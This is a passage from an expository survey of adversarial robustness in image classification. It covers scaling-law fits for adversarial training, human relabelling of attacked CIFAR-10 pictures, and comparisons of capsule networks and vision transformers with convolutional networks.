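Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, included adversarial robustness among dozens of tasks. They argued that the usual formula is too rigid, because real curves often bend, and proposed one that allows for bends. With a single bend it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Far below d the exponent is c₀, far above it the exponent is c₀ + c₁, and f sets how gradual the change is. For robustness, Caballero and colleagues plotted the error under 20 steps of PGD in Xie and Yuille's ImageNet results against the computation a network needs per image. The fitted curve predicted the error of the held-out networks accurately. But Xie and Yuille's depth experiment ran only from 152 to 638 layers, roughly a fourfold range of computation. The formula also needs many measurements because it has six constants to fit, a limitation they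 acknowledge.

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 Wide ResNets with 36 to 266 million weights on CIFAR-10, covering a hundredfold range of training computation. They varied the loss function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the training set included a million generated images. They then divided the range of computation into 19 bins and fitted a power law to the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack in each bin. The exponent was 0.01, so at 60% robust accuracy, ten times as much computation would add about 1.4 percentage points.

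If that curve is taken literally, going from 60% to 90% would take about 10¹⁷ times as much computation. But the exponent is rounded to 0.01, and the unrounded value could put the factor anywhere from 10¹² to 10³⁵. The curve also has no upper limit, so it would eventually pass 100%.

A more serious problem is that the best model reached only 60.14%, when the record was 71%. One run copied a published recipe that had scored 63.58%, but it reached only 59.92%. Debenedetti and colleagues checked their code and settings without finding the cause, and concluded that such recipes may be sensitive to small changes. They also found that robustness improved noticeably faster with computation when the training set included generated images. A study limited to a million of these images could easily underestimate how much computation helps when the data grow too.

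### Network size, data and picture quality in one formula

The most detailed fit is in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They trained eight Wide ResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 pictures. Each network trained on nearly every picture only once, so a larger dataset also meant longer training. Every training step included a ten-step PGD attack and therefore took about nine times as much compute as an ordinary step.

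They also varied the quality of the pictures, mostly by letting a diffusion model take fewer or more steps to make each one. Their measure of quality was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. Zero means no measurable difference. Their seven sets of pictures ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. The formula for the loss on attacked test pictures is

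L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows, while E′ is a floor that neither can lower. Quality enters through the other two constants:

B′ = B·(1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E·(1 + FID)^ε

The fitted values were A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. Since ε is positive and ζ is negative, lower-quality images raise the floor and reduce the benefit of adding more images. The formula also gave good predictions for two image sets not used in the fit.

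Because α and β are nearly equal, extra computation is best spent enlarging the network and the dataset at about the same rate, as other researchers had found for language models. By this standard, the 2023 record-holding network from Wang, Pang and colleagues was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million on more pictures, and reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, up from 70.69%. However, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that for networks trained to have mathematically guaranteed robustness, the gains from extra pictures eventually shrink if the network stays the same size.

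With more compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with 94 layers and 366 million weights on 500 million pictures, counting repeats. Its accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean pictures. The gap between the two scores was 20 points, compared with 43 for the network of Mądry and colleagues in 2017.

This model offers a test of the formula, since its training took about six times as much computation as the largest run behind the fit. For pictures with an FID of 1.65, the network term comes to 0.059, the data term to 0.075 and the floor to 0.561, a total loss of 0.695. Bartoldson and colleagues converted losses to accuracies with a straight line fitted to their other models:

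accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L

The result is 73.7% under PGD. AutoAttack scores tend to be about a point lower than PGD scores, so the formula's estimate was about a point too low.

### A plateau near 90%

If the network and a dataset of perfect pictures both grow without limit, only E remains. That loss of 0.48 corresponds to an accuracy of 89.8%, the plateau that Bartoldson and colleagues report. For their best generator, which has an FID of 1.65, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 84%.

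Halving the gap between the loss and its floor takes about 370 times as much compute, even when the compute is divided in the best way between network size and data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of the time. By their constants, the best use of that compute would be to train a network of about 3 trillion weights on some 45 trillion flawless pictures of ten kinds of object.

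On this estimate, adversarial training keeps improving with capacity and data, as Christiano guessed, but removing the vulnerability would take more compute than any realistic budget allows, as Yudkowsky expected. The estimate assumes that nobody finds a better method, and Bartoldson and colleagues concluded from it that the field needs more efficient training and better architectures.

### Pictures that no longer fit their label

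A ceiling below 100% could result from a flaw in the formula or from some attacked pictures being impossible to classify as the benchmark requires. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures on which their best model failed under AutoAttack. Three members of their team labelled the attacked versions and later the originals, recording their confidence each time. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

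The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly on average. If they were also right on all 7,371 pictures that the model classified correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. The claim that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their label comes from this estimate, but the 10% is an average human error rate and includes errors that the attack did not cause. People scored about 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, so they also got at least a tenth of the originals wrong, because some CIFAR-10 pictures are hard to read even before an attack.

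A stricter count gives a lower number, 727 invalid pictures, or 7.3% of the test set. Bartoldson and colleagues called a picture valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one got it right with high confidence. Some of the invalid pictures had become a blur with no clear object. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had made, for example, a horse look like a dog.

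The benchmark still counts "horse" as the only right answer for such a picture. To score 100%, a network would have to give some labels that people would reject, so a perfect score at 8/255 would not show that a classifier sees as people do. Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping the invalid pictures. Their model then scores 79.49% and the average person 96.46%. Any bias this introduces favors the model, because they looked for invalid pictures only among its failures.

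Even so, a gap of 17 points remains. The other 1,902 pictures, 72% of the model's failures, passed the validity test, and the network was wrong about them. Some pictures are too ambiguous for anyone to expect 100% accuracy, but that doesn't explain why the best model stops at 74%.

The 90.46% figure doesn't measure how robust people are. The changes were computed by AutoAttack to fool this network, not the people looking at them, and nobody can compute gradients through a person to build the equivalent attack. Bartoldson et al. also acknowledge that three colleagues who already knew the dataset are a small sample.

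### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The formula was tested on the record model, which used six times the computation of the largest run in the fit. The figure of 10³⁰ operations is 700 million times the record model's computation. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents matter a great deal, and so does the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three formulas: the one above, a plain power law for the lowest loss reached at each level of computation, and a variant in which poor pictures cause overfitting sooner. The next table uses their straight-line fit to convert the resulting losses to accuracies under PGD. The existing generator in the table has an FID of 1.76.

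| Fit | At 10²⁵ operations, existing generator (%) | Ceiling, existing generator (%) | Ceiling, perfect pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain power law | 88 | none | not estimated |
| Main formula | 80 | 84 | 90 |
| Variant with earlier overfitting | 79 | 85 | 87 |

At 10²⁵ operations, about 7,000 times the computation behind the record model, the plain power law is already 8 points above the main formula. The other two formulas plateau because their equations include an error floor, which the power law lacks. The height of that floor is fitted to the measurements, but only by extrapolating from models whose error was still well above it.

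Converting losses to accuracies adds another uncertainty. The straight line fits the trained models very well, but it must bend somewhere, because it would give an accuracy of 126% at a loss of zero. The 90% estimate assumes that the line stays straight for about 15 percentage points beyond the best models. The close match between the plateau and the human score is therefore weaker support than it looks, since modest changes to either calculation would separate the two figures.

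These scaling laws cover only one dataset of tiny images, one family of networks and one training method. Bartoldson and colleagues noticed that even the ten-step attack used in training can produce an image that looks like something between a horse and a dog, which the network is still trained to label as a horse. Removing such images from training might change the floor, and different architectures might change the exponents.

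In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* that a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of small patches, scored 74.97% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. That is 1.3 points above Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, a gain that would take about three times as much computation on the curve fitted to Wide ResNets. Scale also helped the transformers, since the larger of two scored 72.17% and the smaller 71.31% after equally long training. Training the larger one five times as long produced most of the remaining gain. The result raises the starting point slightly, but it does not show whether transformers have a higher ceiling.

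*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports a different kind of scaling law. It covers 36 ImageNet classifiers, most of them undefended, with training sets ranging from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times as much data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in the success rate of attacks, and ten times as many weights with a 13.4-point drop. Larger models usually had more data as well, so the two effects overlap. The attacks included patterned masks, blurring, noise and changes of artistic style. None used the model's gradients or was limited to a perturbation budget, so the results can't be used to check a fit to robust accuracy at 8/255.

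### The records up to 2026

The 73.71% model was still first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks it first. The transformer of Wu and colleagues has a higher published score but was not on the April list. Hardly anyone seems to be competing for the top places any more. *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 comparison of robust models, counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, the newest from 2024.

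*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reported raising the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28%, but the gain disappeared under a different attack. The method adds a step to trained robust networks that replaces an internal value with its average whenever the two are close. The step's gradient is zero wherever its output is constant. An attack that used a substitute gradient, of the kind Athalye and colleagues used in 2018, cut the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the added step. RobustBench lists a similar fall on CIFAR-100, from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the original network.

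On ImageNet, where the perturbation budget is 4/255, the best leaderboard score in early 2024 was 59.56%. Amini and colleagues reported raising it to 62.12% with the same added step, but what happened on the smaller datasets is a reason for caution about this figure. By June 2026, a transformer from a different group ranked first on the ImageNet leaderboard.

Scaling up brought a much larger gain on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) describes adversarial training of a giant vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a web collection of more than a billion captioned pictures. The model beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points, which puts it at about 71% if the starting point was 59.56%. No single step in the CIFAR-10 record since 2019 had come close to that. Earlier adversarial training on ImageNet had mostly used small networks and 1.28 million pictures, which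 left far more room to grow than on CIFAR-10, where researchers had already generated hundreds of millions of pictures. The slow progress in Bartoldson and colleagues' fit may therefore be particular to CIFAR-10, where researchers have already made the easiest gains. No one has published a comparable fit for ImageNet, so it is unclear where its curve flattens.

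## New architectures: capsule networks and vision transformers

Nearly all the classifiers in the CIFAR-10 record are convolutional networks, including the Wide ResNets behind its scaling laws. A convolutional network slides small filters, often three pixels wide, across the picture and uses the same weights at every position. Each layer combines neighbouring outputs of the layer before, so the network can build up from edges and textures to whole objects. If adversarial vulnerability comes from this design, enlarging such networks may not remove it, but a different design might. Researchers tested alternatives including capsule networks and vision transformers.

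### Capsule networks

A convolutional filter responds when its pattern appears near some position. A capsule is a group of neurons that also describes the pattern's pose, meaning how it is placed and turned relative to the viewer. Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018), in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, gave each capsule a probability that its part is present and a 4-by-4 matrix for the pose. For every larger object that the part could belong to, the capsule casts a vote on that object's pose:

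Vᵢⱼ = MᵢWᵢⱼ

Here Mᵢ is the pose of part i, and Wᵢⱼ is a learned matrix that describes how the part sits within object j. The network recognises an object when the votes of several parts agree.

To find agreement, the network first divides each part equally among the possible objects. It then computes the average and spread of the votes for each object and assigns each part more strongly to the objects where its vote fits. This procedure, called routing, usually takes three rounds. When the viewpoint changes, the poses of the parts and the whole change together, so the votes still agree.

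There is a reason to expect some robustness from capsule networks. The attack on a linear classifier adds up thousands of tiny changes that can be unrelated to each other. To fool a capsule network, the changes would also have to make many votes agree on the pose of an object that isn't there.

The first results were encouraging. On smallNORB, a set of grey photographs of toys in five classes, the capsule network had an error rate of 1.8% with 310,000 weights, compared with 5.2% for an ordinary convolutional network with 4.2 million. Hinton and colleagues attacked both with the fast gradient sign method and with a version that takes several smaller steps, and the capsule network kept far more of its accuracy. Under the one-step attack, its accuracy never fell below 20%, the level of random guessing, while the convolutional network's fell well below that.

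They also checked whether a faulty gradient explained the capsule network's robustness. Its gradient contained fewer exact zeros than the convolutional network's and was only about 100 times smaller, compared with 10¹⁶ times smaller in a known case of numerical failure. However, when they made adversarial examples on one convolutional network, the capsule network did not resist them noticeably better than a second convolutional network did. Its advantage appeared only when the attacker had to compute gradients through the capsules.

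Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, tried four stronger or more varied attacks on an earlier capsule design. They trained capsule and convolutional networks to almost the same accuracy on four datasets, then measured the average size of the changes that fooled them. On handwritten digits, all four attacks needed larger changes to fool the capsule networks, but on CIFAR-10, three of the four needed smaller changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack, for example, fooled the CIFAR-10 capsule network with an average ℓ2 change of 0.23, compared with 0.37 for the convolutional network. Michels and colleagues concluded that capsule networks are as easy to fool as convolutional ones.

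Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, found a likely reason for the early results. They built a capsule network on top of a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, and trained it on CIFAR-10. At a budget of about 8/255, PGD reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 to 0% and that of the capsule network to 17.3%. They suspected that the rounds of routing were obscuring the gradient, so they left routing out of the attack. Their version averages the votes for each class, uses the length of the average as the class's score, and runs PGD on those scores. The resulting images usually fooled the complete network too, reducing its accuracy to 4.83%. They did not count the remaining accuracy as an advantage, because a better attack might remove it and the capsule network had more weights.

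After adversarial training, the capsule network and the ResNet-18 performed about equally. When Gu and colleagues included the new attack in training, the capsule network's accuracy was 44.1% under that attack and 76.4% on clean images. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 43.9% under attack and 79.5% on clean images.

Stronger attacks had meanwhile defeated most proposed defences, so members of Hinton's group had moved from resisting attacks to detecting them. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, by Qin, Frosst and colleagues, describes a detector that redraws the input from the capsule of the predicted class and flags the input if the copy differs too much from it. Gu and colleagues adapted their attack to keep that difference small as well. On a dataset of small grey pictures of clothes, 86% of the altered pictures fooled the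 capsule network and escaped its detector. A convolutional network with the same kind of detector let through 81% under the standard version of the attack.

### How a vision transformer reads a picture

Transformers come from language processing, where they operate on sequences of words. A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts an image into square patches and treats them as the sequence. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 196 patches with 768 colour values each. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector, and a stack of transformer blocks then updates the vectors.

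Each block begins with self-attention, which moves information between patches. For every patch the network computes a query q, a key k and a value v, each a list of d numbers. The output for patch i is a weighted average of all the values:

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

The weight aᵢⱼ is large when the query of patch i matches the key of patch j, wherever patch j is in the image. The rest of the block processes each vector separately. Every block also processes an extra vector that belongs to no patch, and the network predicts the label from this vector after the last block.

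A convolutional network has locality built in, because each filter covers only a small neighbourhood. A vision transformer can relate opposite corners of the image in its first block, but it has to learn from data that neighbouring patches usually belong together. This is why early vision transformers beat convolutional networks only after pretraining on very large datasets.

The difference in design also gave researchers a reason to expect transformers to be more robust. Convolutional networks can pick up the fragile patterns described by Ilyas and colleagues from fine pixel detail, while a network that compares distant patches from the start might rely more on the overall layout. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. They computed adversarial perturbations with PGD at a budget of 2.55/255, split each into a coarse part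 and a fine part, and added only one part to the picture. With the fine part, a medium-sized transformer kept 33.4% accuracy and a 50-layer convolutional network kept 3.3%. With the coarse part, the figures were 55.8% and 59.0%.

The transformer therefore depended less on fine detail, but the complete perturbation still reduced its accuracy to 0.9%, compared with 0.4% for the convolutional network. Shao and colleagues applied the filter after PGD had finished, so the experiment doesn't show how well the transformer would resist an attack that searched for the most effective fine pattern.

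Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, suggested another explanation. They trained small networks to tell apart two pictures, one with a vertical stripe in the centre and one with a horizontal stripe. A convolutional filter recognises a stripe anywhere, so the attack on the convolutional network covered the whole picture with faint stripes. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed a change of 12.6 in the ℓ2 norm to fool the convolutional network, compared with 27.8 for the transformer. However, a plain network with neither filters nor attention needed 25.1, so most of the difference in this example came from removing convolution rather than adding attention. Benz and colleagues called the link between this example and real networks vague.

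### The conflicting results of 2021

Shao and colleagues concluded that vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, as did Benz and colleagues. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) reached the same conclusion after experiments on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. But *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) found that transformers added no security against white-box attacks, and *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) called the two kinds of network "equally vulnerable" to PGD. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) argued that transformers had seemed more robust because the comparisons were unfair.

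The next table shows representative results for undefended models. ViT-B/16 is a medium-sized vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, and DeiT-S is a smaller one. Budgets are in steps out of 255. Where a row gives two budgets, the results are in the same order, with the transformer first.

| Study | Models | Training pictures | Budget | Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
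| Shao and colleagues | ViT-B/16 (87 million weights), ResNet-50 variant (25 million) | ViT: 14 million, then ImageNet; ResNet: ImageNet | 0.26; 2.55 | AutoAttack | 39.8% and 13.2%; 0% for both |
| Benz and colleagues | ViT-B/16, ResNet-50 | ImageNet for both | 0.3; 3 | 20-step PGD | 31.7% and 13.7%; 0.5% and 0% |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | ViTs and ResNets of several sizes | 1.3, 12.8 or 300 million for both | 1 | 8-step PGD | ViTs ahead with the two smaller datasets |
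| Mahmood and colleagues | ViTs, ResNets and large pretrained convolutional networks | Large datasets for all but the ResNets | 8 on CIFAR-10; 16 on ImageNet | PGD with automatic step size | 0% for all |
| Bai and colleagues | DeiT-S (22 million weights), ResNet-50 (25 million) | ImageNet for both | 0.26; 4 | AutoAttack | 22.1% and 17.8%; 0% for both |

Most of the conflict between these results comes from differences in attack budget. Transformers are more robust when the attacker may change each colour value by only a fraction of a step. At about 2.5 steps and above, every undefended model's accuracy is at or near 0%, and both RobustBench budgets are larger than that. Mahmood and colleagues tested only budgets at which undefended models fail, so they could not have seen a difference.

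The smallest budgets are also hard to connect to any real attack. Ordinary image files store colour values in whole steps, so saving the picture would erase a change of 0.26 steps. At 1.28 steps, the smallest budget above one step that Shao and colleagues tested, AutoAttack reduced ViT-B/16 to 0.6% accuracy and the ResNet-50 variant to 0%.

Measured robustness also depends on the strength of the attack. Under the one-step fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, Mahmood and colleagues measured accuracies of 85.2% for a large pretrained convolutional network and 56.3% for their largest transformer. Stronger attacks reduced both to 0%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found that some convolutional networks did better than transformers against a one-step attack but worse against PGD. They suspected the cause was the transformer's first layer, which processes a whole patch at once and may let a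 single gradient step change many pixels in a coordinated pattern. Their PGD attack was mild, with eight steps of one-eighth of a colour level. When the attack starts from the original picture, a colour value can reach the limit only if all eight steps move it in the same direction.

### The same architecture trained in different ways

Differences in training explain much of the remaining gap. Shao and colleagues used published models unchanged, so the architectures also differed in size, data and training method. Their results include four versions of the same medium-sized transformer, which show how much difference training alone makes. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent. Swin-B is a transformer that restricts attention to local windows.

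| Model and training | Clean | 0.26 steps | 0.77 steps | 1.28 steps | 2.55 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet with strong augmentation | 81.3 | 20.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on 14 million pictures | 75.7 | 39.8 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16, augmentation and a convolutional teacher | 81.8 | 42.7 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 76.7 | 59.8 | 26.0 | 8.4 | 0.1 |
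| Swin-B | 82.3 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 variant | 77.6 | 13.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At the smallest budget, the four versions of ViT-B/16 range from 20.4% to 59.8%, a spread of 39 points, which is larger than the 27-point gap between the pretrained version and the convolutional network. The best version was trained with sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even when they are changed slightly. Shao and colleagues compared this to adversarial training that perturbs the weights instead of the image. Swin-B did worse than the convolutional network, so attention does not guarantee robustness even at this tiny budget.

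Shao and colleagues interpreted Swin and similar hybrids differently. They argued that adding convolutional or other local processing to a transformer helps it learn fine detail, which raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness. In a comparison that supports this, putting a ResNet in front of ViT-B/16 raised clean accuracy from 75.7% to 84.0% and lowered accuracy at the smallest attack budget from 39.8% to 27.7%. But a pure transformer trained only on ImageNet with strong augmentation scored even lower at that budget, 20.4%, so local processing cannot explain the whole pattern.

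The studies also disagree about pretraining on unaltered pictures. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that larger pretraining datasets made networks more robust at a budget of one step. Shao and colleagues found no benefit. Two of their convolutional networks, pretrained on 100 million and 940 million web pictures, scored 6.5% and 8.1% at the smallest budget, while the ResNet-50 variant without that pretraining scored 13.2%. Benz and colleagues found mixed results at 0.3 steps. Pretraining raised ViT-B/16 from 31.7% to 36.4%, but a web-pretrained ResNet-50 scored 9.8% and the ordinary one 13.7%. The pretraining methods differed as well as the amounts of data, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of data.

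Measuring the smallest change that fools a network avoids having to choose a perturbation budget. Benz and colleagues did this with two attacks on ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, both trained only on ImageNet and with nearly the same accuracy on its unmodified test pictures. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the transformer needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.41 and the convolutional network 0.37. Under DeepFool, they needed 0.31 and 0.29. The transformer therefore took a 7 to 10% larger change to fool, although it has more than three times as many weights. Both networks fail when a picture is changed by roughly a third of one per cent of the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures.

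Shao and colleagues found better evidence for transformers in a test that doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. The classifier votes over noisy copies of each picture, as in the guaranteed defence that Carmon and colleagues tried, but a second network cleans the copies first. At an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, the guaranteed accuracy was 44.8% for DeiT-S and 26.8% for ResNet-50. It was 34.8% for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network with larger filters, a patch-like first layer and other features taken from transformers. DeiT-S had no extra training pictures, but it had trained with strong augmentation, which may have made it more tolerant of imperfectly cleaned pictures.

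Shao and colleagues knew of the criticism by Bai and colleagues but defended comparing published models as their designers had tuned them. They argued that using a single training recipe for every model may favour some architectures. Their approach is sensible for choosing between existing models but poor for finding out what the architecture contributes, because the results also reflect the designers' choices of data and training.

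### A matched comparison

Bai and colleagues tried to separate the two. They trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which are close in size, on ImageNet alone for 100 passes through the data each. The training recipes still differed. DeiT-S used the AdamW optimiser and three kinds of strong augmentation, without which it overfits badly, while ResNet-50 used the older stochastic gradient descent and no strong augmentation. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50.

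Under AutoAttack, DeiT-S led by about 4 points at a perturbation limit of 0.26/255, but both networks fell to 0% accuracy at 4/255. To compare them at this standard limit, Bai and colleagues trained both adversarially at 4/255 with a one-step version of PGD.

This worked for ResNet-50 but failed for DeiT-S, which reached only about 4% accuracy under a five-step attack. Strong augmentation combined with adversarial changes made the training images too hard to learn from. Bai and colleagues therefore started with weak augmentation and increased it over the first ten passes through the training data, which raised accuracy under the same attack to about 44%. Under AutoAttack, DeiT-S now reached 35.50% accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 26.41%, so at this stage the transformer appeared to have a clear advantage of 9 points.

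Next they swapped parts of the two models' training recipes. When DeiT-S was trained with ResNet-50's optimiser and no strong augmentation, its accuracy under 100 steps of PGD fell from 40.3% to 31.9%, about the same as ResNet-50's 32.3%. The transformer's recipe did not help ResNet-50, because AdamW made its adversarial training collapse and strong augmentation made it unstable.

The activation function did carry over. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, which has a sharp corner at its threshold, while transformers use GELU, which has a similar shape but no corner. The corner makes gradients change abruptly, and adversarial training uses gradients both to make the attack and to update the weights. The table shows what happened when Bai and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU in ResNet-50 and changed nothing else.

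| Adversarially trained model | Clean accuracy (%) | 100-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

The whole 9-point lead disappeared. Any architecture can adopt a smooth activation function, so crediting the gain to self-attention would be misleading. The experiment covers only one pair of small networks on a short training schedule, and each network kept the optimiser that suited it. The result doesn't rule out an advantage for larger transformers trained for longer.

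Patch attacks, which can change a few small areas of the picture by any amount, gave a similar result. Bai and colleagues limited the altered area to 10% of the picture and tested networks without adversarial training. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. The transformer's usual augmentation includes CutMix, which trains the network on partly covered objects. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding a second kind of augmentation raised it to 52.4%, both above the transformer's accuracy.

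The result was different under natural distribution shift, where DeiT-S did better than ResNet-50 on corrupted pictures, on pictures with misleading textures, and by 9 points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult unaltered photographs. Bai and colleagues attributed this lead mainly to the transformer's architecture. Bhojanapalli and colleagues cautioned that ImageNet-A may be unfairly hard for ResNets, because its makers chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Still, the contrast agrees with Barak's point that progress on natural shifts need not bring progress against an attacker.

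### Attacks that use the transformer's structure

Adversarial examples made for convolutional networks often fail on transformers, and vice versa. On CIFAR-10, pictures that Mahmood and colleagues made to fool a large pretrained convolutional network fooled their largest transformer only 5.7% of the time, while pictures made to fool the transformer fooled the convolutional network 42.5% of the time. Networks of the same kind usually shared most of their adversarial examples. Bhojanapalli and colleagues saw even less transfer between the two kinds at a budget of one step. Perturbations made for transformers also looked different, following the borders between patches.

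This suggests a simple defence of keeping one network of each kind and picking one at random for every picture. In a test on ImageNet, pictures altered to fool the transformer always did so, but they fooled the convolutional network only 26.3% of the time. An attacker who used them against the pair would succeed in about 63% of cases, leaving 37% robust accuracy.

Mahmood and colleagues then designed an attack on both networks at once, the self-attention gradient attack. In simplified form, each step is

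x′ = x + α · sign(w₁∇ₓL₁ + w₂ · φ ⊙ ∇ₓL₂)

L₁ is the convolutional network's loss, L₂ is the transformer's, and w₁ and w₂ set the balance between them. The map φ combines the attention weights from all the transformer's layers to estimate how much each part of the picture affects the answer. Multiplying the gradient by φ, pixel by pixel, concentrates the attack on the parts that most affect the transformer's answer. The attack succeeded against the randomly chosen network 91.8% of the time on ImageNet and 74.0% on CIFAR-10, so robust accuracy on ImageNet fell from 37% to 8%.

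The pair did help against attackers without access to the networks. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attacker trained a substitute network on the pair's answers and crafted adversarial images against it. The pair kept 57% accuracy, 26 points more than a single model. But an attacker could train a substitute of each kind and try the combined attack. Accuracy that depends on keeping the weights secret is also weak evidence that the networks have learned the right classes.

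Large patches make transformers more vulnerable to rotations and shifts. Bhojanapalli and colleagues searched through rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 16 pixels for a combination that fooled each network. Transformers with 16-pixel patches did about as well as comparable ResNets, but those with 32-pixel patches did much worse. One advantage of larger patches was that they made transformers rely more on shape and less on texture.

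### What remains after adversarial training

The fairest way to compare architectures is to train each one adversarially and test it against a strong attack at a standard budget. Three experiments come close to this. Each pair of figures in the table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in per cent.

| Alternative design | Convolutional network | Dataset, budget and attack | Alternative | Convolutional |
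|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule network (Gu and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, about 8/255, 40-step PGD | 76.4 and 44.1 | 79.5 and 43.9 |
| ViT-B/4 (Shao and colleagues) | WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-10, 8/255, AutoAttack | 85.0 and 49.2 | 81.6 and 49.3 |
| DeiT-S (Bai and colleagues) | ResNet-50 with GELU | ImageNet, 4/255, AutoAttack | 66.5 and 35.5 | 67.4 and 35.5 |

Accuracy under attack differs by at most 0.2 points in each of the three pairs. Shao and colleagues' transformer was 3.4 points more accurate on clean images, but it had been pretrained on a much larger dataset, and the pretraining didn't improve its robust accuracy. Shao and colleagues trained each network for only 20 passes through the data and suspected that the transformer needed more data or longer training.

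Transformers were also harder to train adversarially. When Shao and colleagues trained their transformer with the fast one-step method, it collapsed in the same way that convolutional networks sometimes do and ended with almost 0% accuracy under PGD. Given this result and the failure that Bai and colleagues had to repair, a low score for a transformer could easily reflect an unsuitable training recipe.

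The later CIFAR-10 result by Wu, Song and colleagues supports the suspicion about training time, because their transformer overtook the best Wide ResNet only after much longer training. It led by 1.3 points, much less than the 9 points ResNet-50 gained on ImageNet from a new activation function.

The giant transformer's 11.4-point gain on ImageNet is weak evidence that the architecture helped, because the model was also much larger than earlier networks and trained on far more data.

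## Web-scale data and CLIP

In 2019, Carmon and colleagues trained an undefended network on half a million extra photographs, and its robust accuracy stayed at 0%. Facebook had already trained classifiers on about a billion Instagram pictures, and Google had used an internal collection of 300 million. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which it had trained on 400 million pictures and the text that came with them. If enough varied data can make a network robust without adversarial training, these networks should be robust.

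### Separating robustness from accuracy

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers on 213 tests. Some tests used natural distribution shifts, such as newly collected photographs, familiar objects in unfamiliar scenes, or neighbouring frames of a video. Others added noise, blur or adversarial perturbations to existing pictures. Thirty of the models had trained on far more pictures than ImageNet's standard 1.28 million.

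A more accurate classifier tends to do better on new photographs too, so a high score there doesn't by itself show robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore compared each model f with what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

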